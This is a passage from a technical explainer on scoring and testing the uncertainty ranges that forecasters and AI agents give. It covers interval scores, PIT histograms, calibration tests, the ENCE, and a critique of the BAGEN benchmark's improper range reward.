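(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance outside the range).

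At the 90% level, 2/α is 20. Moving the upper end out by an hour always adds 1 to the score, but lowers it by up to 20 when the job runs past the original end. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of an overrun is above one in twenty, so the agent should set the upper end at its 95% quantile.

Two of the ten invented jobs show how this works. Job 10 took 57 hours, inside a range 32.9 hours wide, so its score is 32.9. Job 9 had a range 3.29 hours wide but ran 1.455 hours past the upper end, so its score is 3.29 + 20 × 1.455, or 32.4. The narrow range that missed therefore scores about the same as the wide range that contained the outcome. Over all ten jobs, agent A averages 23.3. Agent B, whose ranges are twice as wide and contain all ten outcomes, averages 24.3. The score also closes the loophole with easy and hard jobs, since honest ranges have a better expected score (22.7) than manipulated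 ones (24.5).

Large jobs dominate this average, as they do with the CRPS. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of language models' numerical forecasts, avoids the problem by taking logarithms of the range and the outcome before scoring. On that scale job 9 scores 4.05 and job 10 only 0.68. The score still rewards an honest range because the 95% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 95% quantile. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) prefer the original scale for epidemics, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should bring a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. That makes sense for planning hospital beds, but less so for testing an agent on jobs of very different sizes.

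The confidence level also determines how heavily the score penalizes overconfidence. The table gives expected interval scores when the true value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the range is centred on its mean.

| Confidence level | Honest range | Half as wide | Twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.54 | 2.70 | 3.03 |
| 90% | 4.13 | 6.27 | 6.58 |
| 99% | 5.78 | 21.3 | 10.3 |

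At the 50% level, halving the width of a range worsens the score about a third as much as doubling it does. At 90% the two errors worsen it nearly equally, and at 99% halving worsens it more than three times as much as doubling. An evaluator who worries mainly about overconfidence should therefore ask for ranges at a high level, although a few misses will then account for most of the average score.

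### Several ranges at once

An agent can also give several ranges for the same job. During the pandemic, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations in the United States, asked each team for a median and eleven central ranges, with levels from 10% to 98%. Bracher and colleagues describe the weighted interval score that suits this format. With a median m and K ranges, it is

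(½|y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × interval score over the ranges) / (K + ½).

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α, so each range contributes the sum of its two quantile losses. The term ½|y − m| is the quantile loss of the median. The whole expression is therefore twice the average loss over all the stated quantiles, which is the approximation to the CRPS from the last section. Even a few ranges approximate the CRPS fairly closely. For job 9, a median with a 50% and a 90% range gives (1.55 + 2.76 + 1.62)/2.5, or 2.37 hours, compared with a CRPS of 2.54.

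The score is useful in practice because it splits into a part for width and separate parts for outcomes above and below the forecast. Bracher and colleagues used this to compare two models that forecast flu in the 2016/17 season. The models' ranges were similarly wide, but one had larger penalties for misses and so scored worse, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.25. Yet its coverage was closer to the target, since its 80% ranges contained 88% of outcomes and the other model's contained all of them. A good score doesn't guarantee calibration, so an evaluator should report coverage as well.

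The weighted score is also lenient, like the CRPS. Across 26 flu models the two scores agreed almost perfectly, and two models with tails so thin that their log scores were exceptionally poor still did fairly well on both. Epidemic forecasters still use the format. For example, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same eleven levels and weights.

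### Ranges that no score can elicit

"Give me a range you are 90% sure of" has many correct answers, including the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile and the one from the 1% to the 91% quantile. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, examine which kinds of range are elicitable, meaning that some score has its best expected value only when the agent states a correct range of that kind. No score can elicit "any range with 90% probability", but central ranges, such as the one from 5% to 95%, are elicitable. Many scores work for central ranges, but under mild conditions the interval score is essentially the only one that treats misses on both sides alike and stays the same when a constant is added to both the range and the outcome.

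People often want the shortest 90% range instead of the central one. The two are the same for a symmetric, single-peaked belief, but job durations are usually lopsided. If an agent's belief about a job follows an exponential curve with a mean of 20 hours, short times are most likely and the tail is long. The central 90% range is then 1 to 60 hours, and the shortest is 0 to 46. Because the shortest range starts at zero, the whole 10% chance of a miss comes from the job taking longer than 46 hours.

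No score can reward the shortest range across all the beliefs an agent might reasonably hold. Brehmer and Gneiting illustrate this with two beliefs, given here with numbers for the 90% level. Belief P spreads 90% of its probability evenly over 0 to 1 hours and the other 10% over 2 to 5 hours. Belief Q spreads its 90% over 0 to 2 hours and is otherwise the same. The shortest 90% range is 0 to 1 under P and 0 to 2 under Q. If the agent gives Q even a tiny weight, its shortest range jumps to 0 to 2, because the first hour now holds slightly less than 90%. Expected scores change in proportion to the weight, so they can't jump in the same way. A score that favors 0 to 1 under P will therefore still favor it when Q has a tiny weight, even though the shortest range is now 0 to 2.

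Brehmer and Gneiting prove the result for broader classes of beliefs, but they leave open whether a suitable score exists for some smooth families, such as mixtures of normal curves. They recommend central ranges in practice. An evaluator who needs a range of fixed width, such as a four-hour delivery slot, can ask the agent for the slot most likely to contain the outcome. Counting hits is then enough to reward an honest answer.

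When outcomes are whole numbers, more than one range can qualify as the central 80% range. Suppose an agent expects 0, 1, 2 or 3 failed attempts with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The ranges "1 to 2", "0 to 2", "1 to 3" and "0 to 3" all qualify, and all have an expected interval score of 3, but their coverage runs from 80% to 100%. So when outcomes are small counts, coverage above the stated level doesn't always mean the agent was too cautious.

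### The reward in BAGEN

Some recent tests of AI agents score ranges with formulas of their own. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked agents partway through a task how many more tokens, or how much more money and time, they would need. If the agent answers with a range from L to H and the actual amount is R, its reward is

hit × max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R),

where hit is 1 if the range contains R and 0 if it doesn't. Higher is better. A perfect single guess earns 1, and a range as wide as R itself earns nothing.

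This reward is not proper. Suppose an agent believes that the amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. For any range no wider than its own lower end, the expected reward is

(H − L)(1 − ln(H/L))/100.

For a given width, the average score is highest when H/L is smallest, so the agent should set H to 150, the maximum. The best L then satisfies 150/L + ln(150/L) = 2, which gives about 96.3. The range from 96 to 150 covers only 54% of the probability but scores 0.30 on average. The honest central 90% range, 55 to 145, averages 0.12, partly because it scores zero whenever the amount is below 90. The interval score at the 90% level, where lower is better, favors the honest range, with an expected score of 95 compared with 268 for the range from 96 to 150.

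The hit rate that maximizes this reward also changes with the task. If the agent's belief is spread evenly from 100 to 150, it should state that entire range and will always be right. If the belief is spread evenly from 10 to 150, the best range is again 96 to 150, which covers 38% of the belief. An agent with perfect knowledge of its uncertainty would therefore have hit rates of 100%, 54% and 38% on three tasks that differ only in how predictable they are.

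None of the prompts in BAGEN's appendix specifies a confidence level, so there is no set hit rate that agents should reach. The instruction is to give a range "as tight as possible while still covering the true remaining" amount, and an uncertain agent has to decide how much risk of a miss to accept. A hit rate of 40% therefore isn't enough to show overconfidence, because the agent never stated how often it expected to be right. But one model's hit rate of 6.5% on software repairs is poor on any reading of the prompt.

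One of BAGEN's findings holds despite this objection. In every pairing of model and task type, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. The reward pushes ranges upwards, so it can't explain why agents underestimate what they still need.

The objection matters more for the models that Lin and colleagues trained, because their training reward was the same formula multiplied by 1.8, plus 0.2 for recognizing an impossible task. In their main experiment, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, coverage reached 47% after training. They may be right to take this as evidence that precise ranges are hard for the model, but a perfect forecaster trained on this reward could also give ranges that miss the true value about half the time.

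Before the reinforcement stage, one version of the model covered 90.0% of outcomes and had an average reward of 0.074. A version with 26.3% coverage averaged 0.277, and a model that called every puzzle impossible averaged 0.100. Half the test cases were impossible. The 90% version correctly identified 74.2% of them, which accounts for its 0.074, so its ranges added practically nothing to its reward.

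There is a good case for penalizing those wide ranges. Lin and colleagues had trained the 90% version on ranges about 1,000 tokens wide, in a game with a cap of 2,500. A range that contains the outcome earns nothing only if it is at least as wide as the amount that remained, and a range that wide would be little help to someone deciding whether to let the agent continue. Lin and colleagues argue that a range can contain the outcome and still be too wide to act on. Their formula also puts large and small tasks on the same scale and keeps one very large miss from dominating the average.

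The reward is therefore a reasonable measure of how often an agent gives a tight, usable range that turns out to be right, but a poor measure of whether the agent knows how wrong it may be. Asking for a central 90% range and applying the interval score to logarithms would keep the comparison fair across task sizes without rewarding false precision, but it would lose the protection against wild misses. Capping bad scores would not solve this, because Bracher and colleagues note that a US flu forecasting contest made its log score improper by cutting off very bad scores at a fixed value.

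Gemini 3.1 Pro's published average reward on Sokoban, 0.313, is higher than the formula allows for its hit rate of 8.8%. A hit earns at most 1, so the average over the same cases could not exceed 0.088. The published average must cover different cases or include other rewards.

### Misses and missing levels

BAGEN's reward is zero whether the actual amount is just outside the range or ten times larger. The interval score does count the distance, but two agents that state the same range get the same score on every job, even if one expects far worse overruns. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to ask for more, such as a 99% quantile. Adding wider ranges still leaves the same problem beyond the widest one. Bracher and colleagues point out that with forecasts for more than 50 US states and territories, about one outcome a week would fall outside even a perfect forecaster's 98% ranges.

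The evaluator also has to state the confidence level in the question, because a score can be fair only if the agent knows which level the score will use. Suppose an agent has a calibrated normal belief with a standard deviation of 4 hours, and the evaluator asks for "a range" but scores it at the 90% level. The agent's expected score is 16.5 if it gives its 90% range, 20.9 if it gives its 99% range and 29.3 if it gives its 50% range. All three answers are honest, and their expected scores differ only because the agent has to guess which level the evaluator meant. *FinBench* (2026), a test of agents' financial forecasts, avoids this in its scoring by fixing the level at 80%.

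Scores at different confidence levels are not comparable either. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for ranges on estimation questions, with answers measured in powers of ten. When they raised the requested level from 90% to 99%, the model's coverage rose only from 63% to 64%, but its average interval score rose from 27.9 to 237.6. Most of that increase comes from the formula, which raises the penalty for each unit of distance outside the range from 20 to 200.

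## How can you tell whether stated uncertainty is too small, too large or off-centre?

To tell whether an agent should widen its ranges or shift its estimates, an evaluator needs to know where each outcome fell in its stated distribution. A bad average score or a shortfall in coverage doesn't show which change is needed.

The PIT (probability integral transform) value of an outcome is the probability that the agent gave to a result at or below it. In symbols, u = F(y), where F is the stated cumulative distribution and y is the outcome. The agent forecast 20 hours for job 2, with a standard deviation of 4, and the job took 18. Under a normal distribution, the chance of 18 hours or less was 31%, so the PIT value is 0.31. Job 9, which had the largest overrun relative to its stated uncertainty, has a PIT value of 0.999.

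If the stated distributions are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose the agent states a distribution F, and for any p between 0 and 1 let q be its p-quantile, so that F(q) = p. The PIT value is at most p exactly when the outcome is at most q. If F is the true distribution, that happens with probability F(q) = p, which is the definition of a uniform distribution. The argument requires F to be continuous, but it holds for any shape and scale, so an evaluator can pool PIT values from a three-hour job and a three-month one. Gneiting and colleagues trace the idea back to 1933. Gneiting and Resin credit *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) with popularizing the check and proposing histograms of PIT values.

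### Reading the histogram

The usual histogram has ten or twenty equal bins. This table gives the expected share of outcomes in some bins of a ten-bin histogram when outcomes follow a normal curve.

| Stated distribution | Lowest bin | Middle two bins | Highest bin | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | flat |
| Standard deviation half the true value | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
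| Standard deviation twice the true value | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | hump |
| Mean one standard deviation too low | 1% | 12% | 39% | upward slope |

A U therefore suggests overconfidence, a hump suggests excess caution and a slope suggests bias. Each shape can have other causes, though.

Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warns that a U-shaped histogram can also come from bias that varies from case to case. Suppose an agent's means are one standard deviation too low on coding jobs and one too high on design jobs, with equal numbers of each. Its standard deviations are exactly right, yet 20% of outcomes land in each end bin. Widening the ranges would reduce the U but leave both biases in place. Separate histograms for coding and design jobs would slope in opposite directions, and the agent could correct both by shifting its means.

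A hump can come from assuming the wrong shape of curve. If an agent states only a mean and a standard deviation, the evaluator has to assume a shape to calculate a PIT value, usually a normal curve. Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, notes that the errors of one family of chemical calculations mostly have heavier tails than a normal curve. Suppose the errors follow a very heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) and the agent states their standard deviation correctly. The middle two bins then hold 31% of outcomes and each end bin holds under 6%, so the agent looks too cautious. But overruns large enough to have a 1% chance under the normal curve happen 1.4% of the time. Narrowing the ranges because of the hump would make the agent understate the risk of large overruns even more.

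Testing a system on data it has already used also produces a hump. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) explain in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that fitting a model to an outcome pulls its prediction towards that outcome, which moves the PIT value towards ½. The usual remedy is to refit the model without each case in turn and test it on the omitted case. The resulting PIT values still depend slightly on each other because the fits share nearly all their data. Tesso and Vehtari show that this dependence makes standard tests reject too rarely and miss real faults, and they propose replacements that allow for it.

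### A test on the ten jobs

Ten outcomes are too few for a histogram, but an evaluator can compare their cumulative distribution with that of a uniform distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this in four steps.

1. Sort the PIT values.
2. For each number p from 0 to 1, find the share of PIT values that are at most p. If the agent is calibrated, this share should be close to p.
3. Find the largest gap between the share and p.
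4. Compare that gap with the one that a calibrated agent would exceed only 5% of the time.

The share jumps at each PIT value and stays constant in between, so the largest gap must occur just before or just after a jump. The table shows the gaps just before each jump, which are the larger ones here.

| Job | PIT value | Share of values below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
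| 5 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The largest gap is 0.30. With ten outcomes, the 5% critical value is about 0.41, so the test does not reject calibration. A calibrated agent would show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

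The KS test is weak in the tails. If job 9 had taken 900 hours instead of 9.1, its PIT value would have risen from 0.999 to almost 1, and the largest gap would still be 0.30. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) explains that chance moves the cumulative curve most in the centre and least at the ends. With 100 outcomes, the curve's standard deviation is 0.05 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. The KS test applies the same critical value everywhere, so a gap that chance would rarely produce near the ends can still fall below it.

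### Tests aimed at the tails, the centre or the spread

The Anderson–Darling test corrects for this by dividing each squared gap by the variance that chance would give it. For N outcomes, with G(p) the share of PIT values at or below p, the statistic is

A² = N ∫ (G(p) − p)² / (p(1 − p)) dp.

Smooth tests are designed to detect particular histogram shapes instead. A simple version uses two averages. The average of 2u − 1 should be 0, and it moves away from 0 if the histogram slopes. The average of (2u − 1)² should be ⅓, and it is higher if the histogram is U-shaped and lower if it has a hump. For the ten jobs, the averages are 0.35 and 0.47, which are 1.9 and 1.4 standard errors too high. The test statistic is the sum of the squares of these distances in standard errors, which is 5.7 when calculated before rounding.

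Berkowitz's test converts the PIT values back into what should be standard normal values. Ghalanos, in *BerkowitzTest*, the manual page for a software version, describes the conversion: apply the stated cumulative distribution to the outcome, then apply the normal quantile function to the result. If the forecasts are normal, this simply returns the standardised errors z. A basic form of the test then checks whether their mean m is 0 and their variance s² is 1, using

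N(m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

The full test also checks whether each value depends on the one before. Another version looks only at a tail.

| Test | Result for the ten jobs | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Smooth test, slope and U-shape | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Anderson–Darling | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Berkowitz, mean and variance | 8.4 | 6.6 |

On the same ten outcomes, two of the four tests reject and two do not. An evaluator who ran all four and reported only the worst result would raise false alarms more than 5% of the time, so the evaluator has to choose the test before running any. The KS test is a poor choice for detecting large overruns. The rejections also depend heavily on job 9. Without it, the Berkowitz result drops to 3.2.

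The Berkowitz formula helps show which fault is more likely. The mean of z is 0.83, and its square contributes 6.9 of the 8.4, while the scatter of z around that mean contributes 1.5. The evidence is therefore stronger for means that are too low than for standard deviations that are too small, although ten jobs are too few to rule out either fault, or both.

### Whole-number outcomes and simulated forecasts

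PIT values can't be uniform if the outcome is a whole number. The agent from the last section expected 0, 1, 2 or 3 failed attempts, with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Its stated chance of a result at or below the outcome can only be 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. The standard solution, which Gneiting and Resin build into their definition, is to draw the PIT value at random between the stated chance of a result below the outcome and the stated chance of a result at or below it. An outcome of 1 gets a random value between 0.1 and 0.5. If the agent's probabilities are right, 40% of PIT values fall in that range, spread evenly across it. Each of the other ranges also gets a share of values equal to its width, so the PIT values are uniform overall.

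Because of the randomness, two evaluators with the same data can get different results. For a histogram, they can avoid this by spreading each outcome's weight evenly over its slot. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) uses the randomised version for forecasts that rise in steps. In one of its examples, on a standard test function, a common fitting method chose settings that gave accurate predictions but PIT values far from uniform.

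An agent that reports simulated durations also has a distribution that rises in steps. Its PIT value is the share of simulated durations at or below the actual one. Lis shows that the KS test's false-alarm rate depends on whether the agent makes new simulations for every job. If the agent adds the same 250 past errors to each new estimate, any quirk in those errors distorts every PIT value in the same way. The typical gap is then proportional to √(1/m + 1/n) instead of √(1/m), where m is the number of new jobs and n is the number of past errors. If m and n are equal, a KS test designed to give 5% false alarms would give about 31%. With a separate sample for each job, the quirks largely cancel out. A moving window of the latest errors has the opposite problem, making the gaps smaller than the test assumes.

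### Folding the PIT value

A PIT value of 0.02 and one of 0.98 are equally far from the middle of the stated distribution. Valentin combines the two sides by folding, which replaces u with

v = |2u − 1|.

The value v is 0 for an outcome at the stated median and close to 1 for an outcome far from the median on either side. If u is uniform, so is v.

Folding links PIT values to coverage. The central 90% range contains the outcome exactly when u is between 0.05 and 0.95, or equivalently when v is at most 0.9. The share of folded values at or below 0.9 is therefore the coverage of the 90% ranges. The same holds at every level, so the cumulative curve of v is the plot of actual coverage against stated coverage. Seven of the ten jobs have a v of at most 0.9, so their 90% ranges have 70% coverage.

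A KS test on v therefore checks coverage at all levels at once. The alternative is to test each level separately, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Ten independent tests at the 5% significance level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so evaluators usually apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as these do. An outcome inside the 45% range is also inside the 55% range, so the two coverage figures have a correlation of 0.82. The KS critical value accounts for this overlap.

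Valentin calls the joint folded KS test "strictly more powerful" than the corrected coverage tests, and states that with 100 cases and nine levels it more often detects outcomes that scatter 10% more widely than forecast. But Valentin's weather example contradicts the general claim. On 365 daily temperature forecasts, corrected tests at 18 levels rejected the forecaster for low coverage at several high levels, while the KS test passed it. The difference comes from the critical values. At the 50% level, the KS test is slightly stricter, rejecting coverage below 43.6%, compared with about 42.7% for the corrected test. At the 95% level, the KS test rejects only coverage below 88.6%, while the corrected test rejects coverage below about 92%. The KS test can therefore be more powerful when faults are spread across the middle levels, but it is weaker at the high levels that matter most for safety.

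### Does folding remove bias?

Large biases push folded values towards 1, so a folded test that rejects only for low coverage can detect them. Valentin argues that such a test is "effectively blind to bias" because bias doesn't have this effect, but that is true only of small biases. The table shows the effect of bias when outcomes are normally distributed and the stated standard deviation is right.

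| Bias, in standard deviations | Coverage of 68% range | Coverage of 90% range | Largest gap, ordinary PIT | Largest gap, folded PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3% | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 68.0% | 89.8% | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 66.8% | 88.9% | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 85.8% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 47.7% | 73.6% | 0.38 | 0.21 |

A bias of one standard deviation cuts the coverage of the central 68% range to about 48%. With 365 forecasts, the folded test has a critical value of 0.064, so the test would almost certainly reject a forecaster with this bias. It would often miss a bias of half a standard deviation, which an ordinary KS test would easily detect.

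The algebra shows what folding does to a bias b, measured in standard deviations. Take a central range that extends q standard deviations either side of the mean, and write φ for the normal density. For small b, the coverage falls by about

b² q φ(q).

A bias of b lowers coverage by the same amount as having the right mean but a true variance 1 + b² times the stated one. Folding therefore makes a small bias look like slight overconfidence. The loss of coverage depends on b², so it is tiny for a bias of 0.1 and serious for a bias of 1.

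In the weather example, the forecasts failed the ordinary KS test with a p-value of 0.001 but passed the folded test. Valentin attributes the difference to a small bias that folding removes. With 365 days of data, that p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.10, which a steady bias of a quarter of a standard deviation would produce. Such a bias would leave a folded gap of only 0.015, so passing the folded test doesn't show that folding removes larger biases. A steady bias also fits poorly with the average forecast, which was within a tenth of a degree, or about 0.03 standard deviations, of the average temperature. Lopsided errors, or biases that differ between days and cancel out on average, are more likely.

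The folded test usefully catches large biases, since a 90% range in the wrong place harms someone who relies on it as much as one that is too narrow. But the test can lead to the wrong repair. Valentin recommends increasing the stated variances until the test passes. For an agent with a bias of one standard deviation, this means making 90% ranges about 39% wider to restore their coverage, when shifting every mean would restore it without any widening. An evaluator should therefore also check the ordinary PIT values before changing the ranges.

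### Faults that leave the histogram flat

An ideal forecaster has uniform PIT values, but a forecaster can have them without being ideal. In the toy example by Gneiting and colleagues, the long-run forecaster ignores the day's centre and always states the same wide curve, yet has uniform PIT values by the proof above.

A stranger case is the "unfocused" forecaster, who knows the day's centre but misuses it. This forecaster gives half the probability to the correct curve and half to a copy of it shifted by one standard deviation, up or down at random. Every forecast is wrong, yet the PIT values are exactly uniform. To see why, measure outcomes from the day's centre and let a be the p-quantile of the forecast on an upward day. The downward forecast is the same curve moved down by 1, so its p-quantile is a − 1. With Φ the normal cumulative distribution, the chance of a PIT value of at most p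 is then

½Φ(a) + ½Φ(a − 1).

But this is also the probability that the upward forecast gives to values up to a, which is p by definition, so the errors on upward and downward days cancel exactly.

Hamill's forecaster produces nearly the same result in a different way. Each day it picks one of three faulty forecasts at random: one half a standard deviation too high, one half a standard deviation too low, and one with the right centre but a standard deviation 30% too large. The cumulative curve of its PIT values is never more than 0.0032 from the curve that correct forecasts would give. A KS test would need about 180,000 outcomes for its 5% critical value to be that small.

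Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days. All four histograms were essentially flat, but the scores and widths were different.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% ranges | Width of 90% ranges | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Long-run | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

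For the ideal and long-run forecasters, outcomes follow the stated curve, so the average distance from a forecast draw to the outcome equals the average distance between two forecast draws. The expected CRPS is half that distance. For a normal curve this is σ/√π, which gives 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the long-run one. An evaluator could not detect the long-run forecaster's problem from a score of 0.80 alone, because that is also the best possible score when nobody can know the day's centre. The evaluator needs to compare it with a better-informed forecaster.

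Another check is to average all stated distributions and compare the result with the distribution of all outcomes. The unfocused forecaster fails because its average forecast has a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. Hamill's forecaster also fails, but the long-run forecaster passes.

A forecaster can pass both checks and still give the wrong probabilities. Gneiting and Resin construct one that forecasts three ordered results, such as a job finishing early, on time or late. Its PIT values are uniform and its average forecast matches the average outcome. But when it gives the middle result a 50% chance, that result happens 80% of the time. An evaluator can detect this fault only by grouping the cases by their forecasts.

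## Are actual errors larger where the system says they will be?

If an agent gives one job a standard deviation of 2 hours and another a standard deviation of 10, a manager will probably keep more time in reserve for the second. That makes sense only if the agent's errors really are about five times larger on jobs like the second. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, turned this into a definition. Among all cases with the same stated standard deviation σ, the mean squared error should equal σ²:

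E[(y − μ)² | σ] = σ² for every σ,

where μ is the stated mean and y the outcome. This is a form of conditional calibration, which means calibration within groups of cases and not only over all of them together.

Uniform PIT values don't guarantee that errors are larger where the system says they will be. In an example by Levi and colleagues, outcomes follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecaster draws a random number from the same curve and uses its absolute value as the width of a Cauchy distribution centred on zero. The ratio of two independent draws from that curve follows a Cauchy distribution, so the PIT values are exactly uniform. Yet the stated width is unrelated to the size of the error.

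The definition compares σ² with squared errors from the stated mean, not with the variance of the outcomes. Gneiting and Resin show why this matters with the toy example in which the centre varies from day to day. The ideal forecaster always states a variance of 1, and its squared errors average 1, as they should. But the outcomes have a variance of 2, so a check against that variance would fail the ideal forecaster.

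This check still misses a steady bias if the agent makes up for it by stating a larger variance, as it can under the Dawid–Sebastiani score. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) raises this objection and proposes grouping cases by both stated mean and stated variance, which takes many more cases. A precaution that needs fewer cases is to also check that the average error in each group is close to 0.

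### How averages hide the fault

Suppose an agent states a standard deviation of 1 for half its cases and 2 for the other half, but the true values are the reverse. The average stated variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and the average squared error is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. These averages match even though every stated standard deviation is wrong and the errors tend to be larger where the agent is more confident.

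The average of z squared shows that this agent's stated uncertainties are wrong. It is 4/1 = 4 in the first half and 1/4 in the second, for an overall average of 2.125 instead of 1. This works because z divides each error by its own stated standard deviation, a pairing that is lost when two separate averages are compared. Pernot found the same effect after simulating 5,000 cases with correct uncertainties and shuffling the uncertainties among them. The variance of the errors was still 0.98 times the average stated variance, but the variance of z had risen to 53.8.

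But z squared is an average too, and faults can cancel in it. With three equally common groups, an agent can pass both checks and still be wrong everywhere:

| Stated variance | True variance | Average z² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| Average: 4.67 | Average: 4.67 | Average: 1.0 |

The stated standard deviation is more than twice the true one in the middle group and too small in the other two. An evaluator can see this only by checking each group separately.

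### Grouping cases by stated uncertainty

Real agents may never state exactly the same standard deviation twice, so Levi and colleagues put similar ones together:

1. Sort the cases by stated standard deviation and cut the list into bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, average the stated variances and take the square root. This is the root mean variance, or RMV.
3. In each bin, average the squared errors and take the square root. This is the root mean squared error, or RMSE.
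4. Plot RMSE against RMV, with one point per bin.

For an honest agent, the points lie near the diagonal. Points above the diagonal indicate overconfidence at that level of stated uncertainty. A flat row of points means the stated uncertainties carry no information about the size of the errors. The swapped agent's points would slope downward.

The expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE, condenses the plot into one number. It is the average over bins of

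|RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

For the swapped agent this is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Dividing by RMV penalizes overconfidence more than excess caution. A bin adds 1 to the sum if its stated spread is half the true one, but only 0.5 if its stated spread is twice the true one. Excess caution can never add more than 1 per bin, while the amount added by overconfidence has no limit.

An agent can get a near-perfect ENCE by stating the same standard deviation every time, as long as that value matches its overall error. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation of the stated standard deviations. This is their standard deviation divided by their mean, so it is zero for such an agent. The ENCE is useful for finding faults, but it is not a proper score and shouldn't be used to decide which agent is best.

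The number of bins also affects the result. Suppose that a bin holds k cases with honest, normally distributed errors. Chance alone gives the bin's RMSE a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2k), and the average size of a normal deviation is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The bin therefore adds about 1/√(πk). With M cases in N bins, k is M/N, and an honest agent should expect an ENCE of about

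√(N/(πM)).

This agrees with simulations in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023), which gave about 5% for 5,000 cases in 36 bins. For 150 jobs in 15 bins, the formula gives 18%, which might look like a serious fault to someone who expected zero.

Researchers use very different numbers of bins. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of models that read optical pulse signals, uses 15. *BEACON* (2026), which reconstructs microscope images, sorts pixels into 50 bins before fitting a correction. On the same data, a well-calibrated system would have an ENCE about 1.8 times as high with 50 bins as with 15.

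Pernot's remedy is to compute the ENCE for several numbers of bins, plot it against the square root of the number of bins, and extend the fitted line back to zero bins. For a well-calibrated system, the line should give an ENCE of zero there, within its margin of error. In one set of 13,885 predicted molecular energies, this method reduced an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins to about 2%, which was still distinguishable from zero. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) recommends at least 30 cases per bin. Another way to get a baseline is to simulate outcomes many times from the agent's stated distributions and calculate the ENCE it would get if those distributions were correct.

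To reach a pass or fail verdict, Valentin runs an ordinary calibration test inside each of 3, 5 or 10 bins. The bins share no cases, so if the cases are independent, the Bonferroni correction is only slightly stricter than necessary. For example, testing five bins at the 1% level gives a 4.9% chance of any false alarm, just under the 5% limit the correction guarantees.

Binning is unnecessary if the agent states only a few round error sizes, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10 hours. Wüthrich (2024), in *Auto-Calibration Tests for Discrete Finite Regression Functions*, gives tests for insurance prices that take only a few values. The same tests work here with squared errors in place of claims and stated variances in place of prices. The simplest version is to average the difference between squared error and stated variance at each level, divide it by its standard error, and take the largest absolute value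 across levels. With four levels and plenty of cases at each, this value would exceed 2.49 only 5% of the time for an agent whose stated variances are correct.

### Do the measures agree?

Common measures of how well a model's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors often disagree. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) compared such measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, and applied four standard corrections to the models' stated uncertainties on the real data. For nearly every dataset and correction, at least one measure improved while another got worse, so a researcher could make almost any correction look successful by choosing which measure to report.

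To find out which measures to trust, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated forecasts and then damaged them. The ENCE was among the measures that most consistently got worse, and they recommend it. Most proper scores missed the simplest damage, a 10% cut in every standard deviation. But the study counted only changes of at least 3%, and for normal errors this cut raises the CRPS by just 0.3%. The same cut raises the ENCE from near zero to 11%, which is a very large relative change. The result shows that the ENCE is sensitive to miscalibration, but it doesn't show that proper scores rank forecasters badly.

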